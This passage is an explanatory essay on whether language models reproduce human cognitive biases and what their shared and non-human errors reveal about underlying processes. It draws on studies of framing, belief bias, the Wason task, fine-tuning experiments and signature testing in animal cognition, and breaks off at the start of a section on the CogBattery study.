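# Language model biases that people do not show, and what they say about shared cognition

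## What is being claimed about people and language models?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further as assistants. When researchers give these systems questions from the psychology of judgment, the replies often contain the same errors that people make, and some readers conclude that the models think, form concepts or even value things as people do. But the models also make errors that seem unlike ours. A model may choose an answer because it is first in a list or is labeled A. It may reply differently when only the formatting of a question changes, fail to use a learned fact in the reverse direction, or rate its own writing above equally good writing from elsewhere. How much these errors should weaken the conclusion that models are like people depends on which of several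 things people mean by it.

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2022), an essay on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, Jan Hendrik Kirchner adapted well-known psychological tasks and gave them to five models, all very small by current standards. One prompt was meant to bring out the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect influences judgments of everything else about them. The models continued it in a positive tone, the larger ones more strongly. Kirchner's explanation was that text on the internet tends to keep to one emotional tone, so a system that has learned to keep the tone steady will show a halo effect without any theory of persons. He then asked whether this simpler account might be the better one for people too.

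Kirchner also gave models the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. People read about an outspoken former philosophy student and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the longer description, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Kirchner's models mostly chose "bank teller", the correct answer, but when he reversed the options, their choice followed the order and not the content. A commenter asked, half in jest, whether GPT just becomes more likely to pick "1" from any list as it grows. If so, the order of the options explains the models' apparent success, and the reverse order would have made them appear to commit the human fallacy.

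### How a model comes to answer questions

A language model receives text as numbers rather than as letters or words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network takes this sequence and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred such steps.

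The network's predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a current model has billions. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting them. The network predicts the next token in a passage and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero if p is 1, about 0.7 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people.

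People wrote the training text, so their habits, including their errors, are part of what the network learns to predict. The training penalty does not depend on how important a word is. The network is trained to predict the letter after "Answer:" in an exam paper in the same way as a word that is crucial to an argument, so it would not be very surprising if a model learned patterns in the layout of questions as well as in their content.

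A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce ten more questions, as on a school worksheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means they change its weights by training it further on a chosen set of texts, in this case examples of good replies. They then have the model write many replies, score them (by human judgment, another model or an automatic check) and shift the weights toward the replies that scored well. A quirk can therefore enter during pretraining or post-training. A model can also get information from its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers say the model has this information "in context".

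### What counts as a bias

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) uses human biases as a source of hypotheses about model errors. It defines these biases as "systematic patterns of deviation from rational judgement", which excludes random errors. The usual human example is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, in which a disease threatens 600 people and there are two programmes to choose from. When the programmes are described by how many people will be saved, most people prefer the one that saves 200 for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When they are described by how many will die, most prefer the gamble, although 200 saved and 400 dead are the same outcome. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

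The definition depends on what the question warrants, which is sometimes open to dispute. Thorstad proposed ways in which three alleged biases in language models could be reasonable. These were effects of background knowledge on conditional reasoning, availability bias in extracting drug interactions from data, and anchoring (a pull toward a value already mentioned) in code generation. He did not defend framing effects, and thinks there is good evidence that they are real and undesirable in models. This kind of dispute mostly does not arise for the quirks that seem peculiar to models, such as choosing an option because of the letter printed beside it, which hardly anyone would defend as reasonable.

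### Three claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary, and it says yes, as most people would. The weakest conclusion is that models give answers like ours. A stronger claim is that they reach those answers by similar processes, for example by weighing the friend's privacy against the reader's curiosity rather than by matching the question to similar ones in the training text. A different claim is that models have similar concepts and values. If so, a model would consider the same things wrong as we do, including in cases nobody has written about, and those judgments would affect its behavior as much as they affect ours.

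Answers can match while processes differ, and a recent experiment on shopping shows how one can test for this. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, started from a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues. On this theory a shopper first sorts the situation into a category, such as a treat or a routine purchase, and the category then sets how much attention goes to quality and how much to price. The value of a product with quality *q* and price *p* is

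*u* = α_Q · *q* − α_P · *p*

where α_Q and α_P are the two attention weights. A setting that suggests pleasure, such as a farm shop, should raise α_Q relative to α_P, and the shopper becomes readier to buy the expensive jam. The theory thus predicts a change in the choice and also a particular change behind it.

Sun and colleagues gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium version of 100 products, with five types of cue that suggested either pleasure or practicality. Every model chose the premium product more often under the pleasure cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Judged by these choices alone, the models resemble people. The researchers then varied the price and quality of the premium product separately to measure how sensitive each model was to each. They could do this for ten of the models, giving fifty pairings of a model with a type of cue.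 In only 26% of these did the pleasure cue make the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people. In 12% it did the opposite on both counts, and in the remaining 62% only one of the two sensitivities moved as predicted.

This is fairly good evidence against a shared process, with two qualifications. No group of people answered the same questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from theory and earlier studies, and the conclusion holds only to the extent that the theory describes people correctly. The models also partly matched the theory. Cues had their largest effect when the type of purchase was unclear, as one would expect of a system that first sorts situations into categories. The sorting may therefore be human-like even if the reweighting is not, and evidence about one step of the process does not settle the others.

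Some researchers use language models to simulate human participants. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) warns that reproducing a bias does not confirm that a model simulates human thought. Cognitive load, meaning extra demands on attention or memory, changed the framing effect in people. Models told to act like humans, with no mention of biases, mostly failed to reproduce the way load and bias interacted in people. The study presents this finding as preliminary.

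The claim about processes still has serious defenders. Part of its appeal is that the two fields share vocabulary. Sun and colleagues observe that attention, memory and internal representation, on which they build their theory of human choice, have natural analogues in the transformer, the network design behind most current models. In linguistics, some researchers use neural networks as models of how people know and process language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) describes this work as assuming that a network can stand in for a theory of the human mind that nobody has yet spelled out, and presents objections from other linguists. One objection is that language models do not separate what is correct from what is likely. Speakers can tell that a very improbable sentence is perfectly grammatical, but a system trained on probabilities has no obvious reason to make that distinction.

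The inference can also go from models to people, as in Kirchner's remarks on the halo effect. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes the tendency to see human minds as language models. It accepts some such comparisons, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but it argues that similar language is not sufficient evidence of similar cognitive architecture. Treating it as sufficient is equally damaging whether the inference goes from models to people or from people to models.

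The claim about concepts and values does not depend on the claim about processes, just as two surveyors can measure a field by different methods and still mean the same thing by its area. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide for psychologists, takes roughly this position, arguing that models learn in ways unlike human development but that their internal representations often align with human cognitive structures. The claim about concepts matters most to people who hope that training on human text will bring human values with it, which is known as alignment by default. They reason that nobody can predict human writing well without some grasp of what people care about, so pretraining will build concepts such as harm and fairness, and post-training need only attach the assistant's behaviour to them. If the model's concept of harm has the same boundaries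 as ours, an instruction to avoid harm should carry over to situations that no one foresaw. If it agrees with ours only on common cases, it may differ in exactly those situations. Kirchner later took up the related problem of translating concepts between different world-models, which would be unnecessary if the concepts were certain to match. In November 2022 his newsletter, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, carried an essay with Samuel Nellessen on such translation as a way of getting machines to learn what people value.

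### Four grades of "no human counterpart"

A non-human quirk is a systematic bias that language models show but that people, in comparable tests, do not show or show only in a very different form. Some of these biases carry much more weight than others, so it helps to sort them into four grades.

- Absent in people: a change to a prompt's syntax that leaves its meaning alone alters a model's answer, and people who see the same change answer as before.
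- Opposite in direction: a cue that should make shoppers care less about price and more about quality has the reverse effect on a model, as in 12% of the pairings that Sun and colleagues tested.
- Same direction, very different size: paying by gift card makes models only a little readier to buy the premium product, where the same cue moves people a good deal.
- Same behaviour, different cause: a model shows a framing effect because it has read about framing effects.

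The first of these examples is conditional. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on how sensitive models are to spurious changes of syntax, but that work establishes only how models behave, not how people do. The gift-card example comes from their own experiment, which tested five cues. The gift-card cue had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the cue that presented the purchase as a treat. They note that similar interventions change human behaviour substantially, but those human effects come from other studies with other measures, so the sizes of the human and model effects are only roughly comparable.

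The example of a different cause rests on a hypothesis in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) that models copy human behaviour even when the text labels it as biased, so scientific papers about biases may strengthen those biases in models. Nobody thinks people fell for the disease problem in 1981 because they had read about it. This grade is the hardest to detect because the answers look the same as they would if models and people shared a process. The other three grades are direct evidence against the claim that models give answers like ours, while this one bears only on the claim about processes.

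The following sections place each quirk on this scale, though its place can change with better evidence about people. For example, Kirchner found that five small models answered the Linda problem by choosing whichever option came first, regardless of what it said. He pointed out that question order also affects people's answers in surveys. That would make his result a difference of size rather than a bias absent in people, since order influences people's answers but completely determined those of the models.

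## Which human biases do language models reproduce, and where do they come from?

Some of the best evidence that models err as people do comes from logic. Suppose all students read and some people who read are professors. It does not follow that some students are professors, since the professors who read may not include any students. Replacing "are professors" with "write essays" leaves the logic unchanged, but people accept the argument far more often, presumably because they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is a content effect, meaning that a problem's subject matter affects a judgment that should depend only on the problem's form. In a well-known 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

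### Belief and logic

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether people and several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, judge an argument by its logic or by how believable its conclusion is. They wrote new problems modelled on existing ones, so that the models could not simply have memorised them. People and models answered the same new problems, which makes the comparison more direct than most in this literature. Both answered more accurately when belief and logic agreed, and the main mistake for most was to accept a believable conclusion whatever the argument for it. Individual problems that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, even among problems of the same type. Models also favoured one answer more decisively on problems that people answered quickly.

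The same study also used the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check whether every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choices are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally improved more than the human participants did. In this sense the models amplified a human bias, although most of the human participants scored near chance on every version, so realistic content had little effect on them.

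On this task, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often included a card such as F, to which the rule does not apply. Lampinen and colleagues think this may indicate that people and models use different processes. They also report that some models' errors were closer to the human pattern under another scoring method, so the evidence is not very strong either way.

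Belief bias seems to shrink as models improve. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy where they conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points in the strongest models and as high as 46.9 in the weaker ones. The large gaps are hard to interpret because half of the problems used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable ones. A model that tended to reject any unfamiliar argument would therefore also appear to have a belief bias. This does not affect the finding that the strongest models had almost no gap.

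Earlier models followed a similar course. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) summarises a 2023 study in which Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave OpenAI's models questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Small models made odd errors, larger ones made the errors that people make, and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly. This suggests that making human-like errors was a stage the models passed through. People seem to have more trouble getting past such errors. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract Wason problems.

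The bias has not gone away everywhere. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted a 2026 task to separating the logic of syllogisms from their content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a description of one entry, gives the scoring rule as

Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE is the size of the content effect. A system that ignores believability keeps its full accuracy as its score, and any other system loses some of it.

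### Gambles, forecasts and the split between preferences and beliefs

Suppose someone gives you $1,000 and then offers you a choice between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. Now suppose they give you $2,000, and you must either lose $500 for certain or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people now choose the toss. In both cases the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the toss leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000, so the problems differ only in their description. Kahneman and Tversky published this pair in 1979, and it works in much the same way as the disease problem.

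In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave this pair and 15 other classic tests to 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, 100 times each. They counted an answer as human-like if it matched the usual human error and as rational if it agreed with standard economic theory. Six tests concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

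More advanced models were more human-like on the preference tests but more rational on the belief tests. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers on one of the six preference tests, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers on two of the ten belief tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. The researchers found the same split when they asked models to invest in stocks based on price charts, which involves preferences, and to forecast the next values in a series, which involves beliefs.

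This supports the claim of human likeness better than a simple count of biases would, because human-like answers on preferences became more common as models became more capable. However, the evidence comes from a working paper by Bini and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so it does not show whether the trend continued. Their definition of rationality is also narrow in places. In the pair above, a rational answer means taking the safe option both times, so a model that chose the toss both times would be classed as "other", even though it also treated identical problems identically.

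Belief questions usually have a correct answer, but preference questions often do not. Better models should find correct answers more often, however similar they are to people. On preference questions, there is less to move their answers away from what people usually say.

### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, ran the largest of these tests. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, filled in the details in many ways, and collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. They report that the rate of bias-consistent behaviour, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model with about half a billion weights.

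These percentages do not show how closely the models resemble people, because no people answered the questions. Some questions offer only two or three options, so a model answering at random would also give many answers that count as biased, and the smallest models may have done little more than that. The scoring is also open to dispute. One question describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and asks which is the therapist. The researchers count choosing the person in the shirt as biased because they consider both equally likely. But clothes are evidence of a person's job, and it would be strange to ignore them. Another question treats it as biased to prefer 100 coins for certain to a gamble worth 150 on average, though a cautious person could easily defend that preference.

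The framing questions are better evidence of bias because the biased answer is clearly a mistake. In one, the reader chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. On the framing questions, Gemma-2-9b gave the biased answer 84% of the time and o4-mini 6% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B are the same size and come from the same developer, but the developer trained QwQ-32B to reason at length before answering. Qwen2.5-32B gave the biased answer in about 40% of cases and QwQ-32B in about 18%. Knipper and colleagues did not see comparable gains from such training on the other biases.

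Bias mostly fell as models grew, and most of the drop came below 32 billion weights. More detailed prompts usually reduced bias, but they strengthened one bias, the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain. This may be because the added detail drew attention to the behaviour.

### Errors that people do not make

Language models often make different errors from the ones people make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave twelve classic tasks, ten times each, to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. They classified the answers by whether they were correct and whether they were human-like, considering the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In all seven models, errors that were not human-like outnumbered those that were. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, at 21.7% of its answers, but another 44% of its answers were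 wrong in other ways.

One Llama 2 answer shows why it helps to read a model's reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins two times in three, but many people say it makes no difference. Llama 2 gave the same answer, but its explanation was that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, so the outcome was the same. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classed this as unlike a human answer, though a study that recorded only the final choice would have counted it as a human bias.

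The researchers also gave the models easier versions of three tasks, on which people do better. Apart from the Llama 2 models, the models improved on only one, a question about the probability of having a disease after a positive test. The researchers suggest that the original wordings were easier for the models because the models had probably read them in training.

They also found that a single model would answer the same question differently across runs, sometimes correctly and sometimes illogically, and they regard this inconsistency as another way in which models are irrational. Bini and colleagues observed the same variation but treated each run as a separate participant, which makes it no stranger than disagreement among a hundred people. Neither reading is obviously right. A model has no memory of its earlier runs, so it cannot be expected to repeat an earlier answer, but its runs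 all share the same weights, unlike separate people. Whether inconsistency counts as a quirk depends on which reading one chooses, so I would not rely on it much.

Models and people differ more clearly in a forecasting experiment by Bini and colleagues. Each value in the series depended partly on the one before, and people usually overestimate this dependence. A more detailed description of the process made the large models' forecasts more biased, but it had made no difference in the original experiment with people.

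### Copied, memorised or arrived at independently

The simplest explanation for why models share human biases is that they copy human mistakes from their training text. Lampinen and colleagues describe an alternative, in which people and models acquire the same bias separately because it helps both. Most of what people encounter is believable, so believability is a useful guide to whether a conclusion is true. Most of the text a model encounters is believable too, so favoring believable statements will help it predict the next word. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment could not separate these explanations, and they proposed changing a model's training to see which features of it produce the bias.

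Memorising test items is a narrower form of copying. The best evidence of it is that models sometimes name the puzzle they are answering. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine of ten runs of the classic version but never in the easier version. A model that recognises a puzzle may answer correctly because it has read the solution, or wrongly because it has read about the usual mistake. New problems, like those of Lampinen and colleagues, rule out memory of particular items, although a model may still have learned the general pattern.

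In one attempt to reduce bias, Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings on human errors and told them to avoid those errors. On three questions about risk, rational answers instead fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. This fits the hypothesis in *Mimicry without understanding* that scientific descriptions of a bias can strengthen it in models, although here the description was in the prompt, not the training text.

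### Pretraining or post-training

The similarity might also come from post-training. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human judgments makes the preferences of advanced models more human-like, but they did not test this. Itzhak and colleagues (2024) found that post-training strengthened several biases or made others appear that were absent before. Their finding leaves open whether post-training creates the biases or only exposes ones already learned in pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment called cross-tuning to separate these two possibilities.

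1. They chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published both the models and the instruction data (example requests with good replies) used to fine-tune them. OLMo's data was a set called Tulu-2, and T5's was a set called Flan.
2. They fine-tuned each model on its own data three times, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the examples. This showed how much the biases vary by chance.
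3. They then swapped the data, so that OLMo learned from Flan and T5 from Tulu-2, again with three seeds each.
4. They measured 32 biases in every resulting model. For each bias they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing a biasing element, such as an irrelevant number, and scaled the difference to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means a bias in the human direction.
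5. They treated each model's scores as a single list and asked which models had similar lists: those with the same pretraining, or those with the same instruction data.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a standard measure of how distinct groups are, where 1 is the best possible score, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. A program that divided the models into two groups without information about their training reproduced the division by pretraining, with two exceptions. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two sets of instructions.

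Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their own scores for the original models suggest a more complicated story.

| Bias | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing a certain outcome | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias on invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

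The models showed almost no bias before fine-tuning. The researchers think pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. The swap supports this. On the certainty effect and on valid arguments, most models built on OLMo kept negative scores and most built on T5 kept positive ones, whichever instructions they learned from. Pretraining therefore seems to have largely determined the direction of the biases.

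The OLMo column is also evidence that copying does not fully explain the biases. OLMo and T5 both learned from text that people wrote, and people show belief bias on valid arguments, but OLMo showed the opposite bias after fine-tuning. Something in how each model learned must therefore matter as well as the errors in the text. The experiment cannot identify what it is, because the models differ in both network design and training text, and "pretraining" here covers both differences.

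Another reason for caution is that a score of 0.104 indicates only loose groups. The researchers also used a fine-tuning method that needs less computation because it adjusts a model through a small set of added weights, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have reduced Flan's influence. They tested fine-tuning on example replies but not the later training on human judgments that Bini and colleagues suspect, so that conjecture remains open.

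### Is the process similar?

A bias could come from pretraining and still work in a model much as it does in a person. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside the network for the process behind such a bias. They asked models whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether statements were true. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one.

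While a model computes an answer, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states over the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v*(validity) = mean state for "valid" − mean state for "invalid"

They built a vector for plausibility in the same way, from statements that the model classified as true or false. It pointed in a similar direction to the validity vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Vectors for unrelated distinctions, such as harmful against harmless, were much less similar to the validity vector. Adding the plausibility vector to the model's internal state could change its judgments of validity, and adding the validity vector could change its judgments of plausibility. Models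 whose two vectors were more similar tended to show a larger content effect.

In these models, the representation of "this follows" overlaps with the representation of "this is true", so the bias is not a matter of matching a question to a remembered answer. The method may exaggerate the overlap, because the researchers sorted arguments by the model's own answers. A biased model calls more of the plausible arguments valid, so some plausibility will get into the validity vector. But the vectors remained similar when the model reasoned step by step, which cut the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer. This suggests that the overlap is not just a by-product of biased answers. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) traced the same mixture to particular parts of the network,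 where they found reasoning mechanisms that work independently of content but are entangled with knowledge of the world.

Language models' reasoning resembles one account of human reasoning, in which a quick judgment of plausibility competes with slower work on the logic. Extra reasoning helps both models and people. In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the people who spent longest on the Wason task did better than the rest, at least with realistic rules. But the usual theory of human reasoning has two systems, one intuitive and one deliberate, which Bertolazzi and colleagues note that brain studies associate with different neural substrates, whereas a language model uses a single network for both. Lampinen and colleagues, however, argue that if one network can produce both biased and careful answers, people may not need two separate systems to do so either.

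## What can a shared or unshared error show about the process behind it?

Researchers can rarely look inside a network as Bertolazzi and colleagues did, so most comparisons of people and models use only their answers. Errors are usually better evidence about a process than correct answers, because many processes lead to the right answer and fewer lead to the same wrong one.

Suppose an exam question has five options, 80% of students choose the right one, and the rest spread evenly over the four wrong ones. Two students working independently will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1% of the time (4 × 0.05²). If one copies from the other, both will be right 80% of the time and give the same wrong answer 20% of the time. Copying makes a shared right answer 1.25 times as likely and a shared wrong answer 20 times as likely. The ratio for wrong answers is smaller when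 the mistake is common. If everyone who gets the question wrong picks the same tempting option, independent students will share it 4% of the time, and the ratio falls to 5.

A shared error is evidence that two sets of answers are connected, which is why examiners use shared errors to catch copying. The connection could be a common way of thinking, or one party could have seen the other's answers. This makes errors that language models share with people hard to interpret, because the models are trained on a great deal of what people write.

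### Signature testing

Psychologists who study animals have faced a version of this problem for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* calls it underdetermination, meaning that the same behaviour often fits several hypotheses about the cognition behind it. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* discusses an experiment by Amanda Seed and colleagues in which rooks had to get food out of a clear tube containing a working trap and a harmless decoy. Seven of eight rooks learned to do it, and all seven then solved a second tube with a different decoy. They might have understood how traps work, or they might have learned to avoid the hole with a black disc at the bottom, a rule that worked for both tubes. The researchers then built two more tubes with no useful cue in common, and only one rook, Guillem, solved both. The paper argues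 that a powerful form of learning by association could explain even Guillem's success, and that researchers would learn more from errors, biases and limits.

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues made the general case for this, for machines as well as animals, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). Success testing checks whether a subject can solve a problem. Signature testing looks for the characteristic pattern of errors, biases and limits in how the subject tries to solve it, and uses that pattern to rule out explanations. Signatures differ in how many explanations they rule out. Taylor had already complained in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015) that a century of success testing had produced much debate and little progress. *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, by contrast, describes the usual strategy of demonstrating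 new capacities in a species as "wildly successful".

*Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) illustrates the method. Six kea, parrots from New Zealand, watched an experimenter take a token from each of two jars, then chose one of the experimenter's closed hands. Only some tokens earned a reward. The table gives the contents of the jars and which jar each of three possible strategies would favour.

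| Condition | Jar X | Jar Y | Choose the most rewarding tokens | Avoid the most unrewarding tokens | Compare proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 rewarding, 20 not | 20 rewarding, 100 not | X | X | X |
| 2 | 20 rewarding, 4 not | 20 rewarding, 100 not | No preference | X | X |
| 3 | 57 rewarding, 63 not | 3 rewarding, 63 not | X | No preference | X |

All three strategies can produce success in condition 1. In their first 20 trials, four of the six kea chose jar X more often than chance in condition 2, and all six did so in condition 3. Capuchin monkeys fail the control in condition 3, which suggests that they simply avoid the jar with the most unrewarding tokens. This failure is better evidence of their strategy than any success in condition 1 could be.

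Bastos and Taylor call the result conclusive evidence that kea compare proportions, which seems too strong. A bird that chose the jar with more rewarding tokens, and looked at the unrewarding ones only to break a tie, would also pass all three conditions. A smaller problem with the procedure, reported in Bastos and Taylor's (2020) *Addendum*, is that the birds may have been able to see the tokens' colours in 10 of the 432 trials that could be checked on video.

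Signature testing therefore narrows the possibilities but may not leave only one. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that it can overcome the stronger version of the problem, and argues that some earlier experiments had already narrowed the possibilities in much the same way. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) concludes that behaviour alone is not enough, because very different internal processes can produce identical outputs, and proposes that researchers also compare the systems' internals.

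A language model may reproduce a human bias because the bias appears in its training text. Kea have not read about human errors, so if they made the same mistake as people, we would not suspect copying. A bias that is common in a model's training text is therefore weaker evidence of a shared process in the model than the same bias would be in kea.

### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels, and he used a cash register as his example. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves, in this case adding up prices, and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementational level covers the physical parts that perform these steps, which might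 be gears, chips or, in a person doing the same sum, neurons.

A shared bias is mainly evidence at the computational level. If people and models both accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, both are probably judging something closer to whether the conclusion is true than whether it follows. Lampinen and colleagues offer an explanation at this level when they suggest that believability is a useful guide for both kinds of learner. This explains why the judgment would depend on believability, but not the steps that produce it.

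Evidence that people and models follow the same steps requires closer agreement than a shared bias. The same individual problems should be hard for both, and the same changes to a problem should help or hurt both. In Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment, the models matched the theory of human behavior in outcome but mostly not in algorithm. A shared bias shows almost nothing about implementation, since one algorithm can run on very different hardware.

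The claim that people and language models share cognition is mostly about Marr's algorithmic level, which covers both processes and representations. Shared biases are therefore weaker evidence for it than they may appear.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change one's opinion of two competing hypotheses. The hypotheses here are that a model shares some process with people, and that it imitates human text by a different process. The rule is

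odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | shared process) / P(observation | imitation)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers below are invented for illustration and start from even odds, a probability of 0.50 for each hypothesis.

| Observation | Probability if the process is shared | Probability if the model imitates | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared process afterwards |
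|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human-like bias | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| The same bias and a non-human quirk | 0.2 for the quirk | 0.6 for the quirk | 0.33 for the quirk | 0.30 |
| The same bias and a quirk due only to how text is encoded | 0.6 for the quirk | 0.6 for the quirk | 1.00 for the quirk | 0.56 |

The bias has little effect because imitation also predicts it. The quirk has a larger effect because it is less likely if the process is shared. Its probability in that case is still 0.2, since a model could share one process with people and differ from them elsewhere.

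If a language model makes an error only because it reads text as tokens, the error would occur whether or not the model's later processing resembled ours, so it doesn't change the probability of that resemblance. Similarly, someone who misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 will get the wrong total, but the mistake is not evidence about how they add.

The result is sensitive to these probabilities, and people who disagree about shared cognition often disagree about them. Someone who thinks a system with human-like processes could easily have the quirk might put the probability of the quirk in such a system at 0.5 instead of 0.2, which would raise the final figure from 0.30 to 0.52. Some human-like patterns, though, are unlikely to come from imitation. If imitation had only a 0.3 chance of producing a bias, the bias alone would raise the probability of a shared process to 0.75. Lampinen and colleagues'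 finding that models favoured one answer more decisively on problems that people answered quickly may be an example. People rarely write down how long they took to answer, so a model would have trouble learning response times directly from text, although easy problems may be easy for both people and models.

### Ten biases from one source

One bias may be weak evidence, but the likelihood ratios from several biases can be multiplied if, under each hypothesis, seeing one bias does not make the others more likely. Ten likelihood ratios of 1.29 would then give about 12.3, which would raise the probability of a shared process from 0.50 to 0.93.

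A model trained on human text probably does not acquire each human bias independently. Suppose that imitation has a 70% chance of producing all ten biases and a 30% chance of producing none. Suppose also that a shared process has a 90% chance of producing all ten and otherwise produces none. Observing all ten biases is then no stronger evidence for a shared process than observing one. If imitation and a shared process were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a shared process is 56% in both cases.

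The truth probably lies between these cases, since OLMo showed a reversed belief bias in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that models do not absorb all human errors together. Several quirks or several models may not be independent evidence either, because the quirks may have one cause and different developers train on much of the same text.

### CogBattery

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, compared people and models by the kinds of errors they make as well as by the direction of their biases. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with publicly available weights and compared their results with published human data for each task. The models came from 23 families, such as Qwen and Llama, and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion weights. To estimate the uncertainty of their averages, they resampled whole families so that related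 models would not count as independent evidence.

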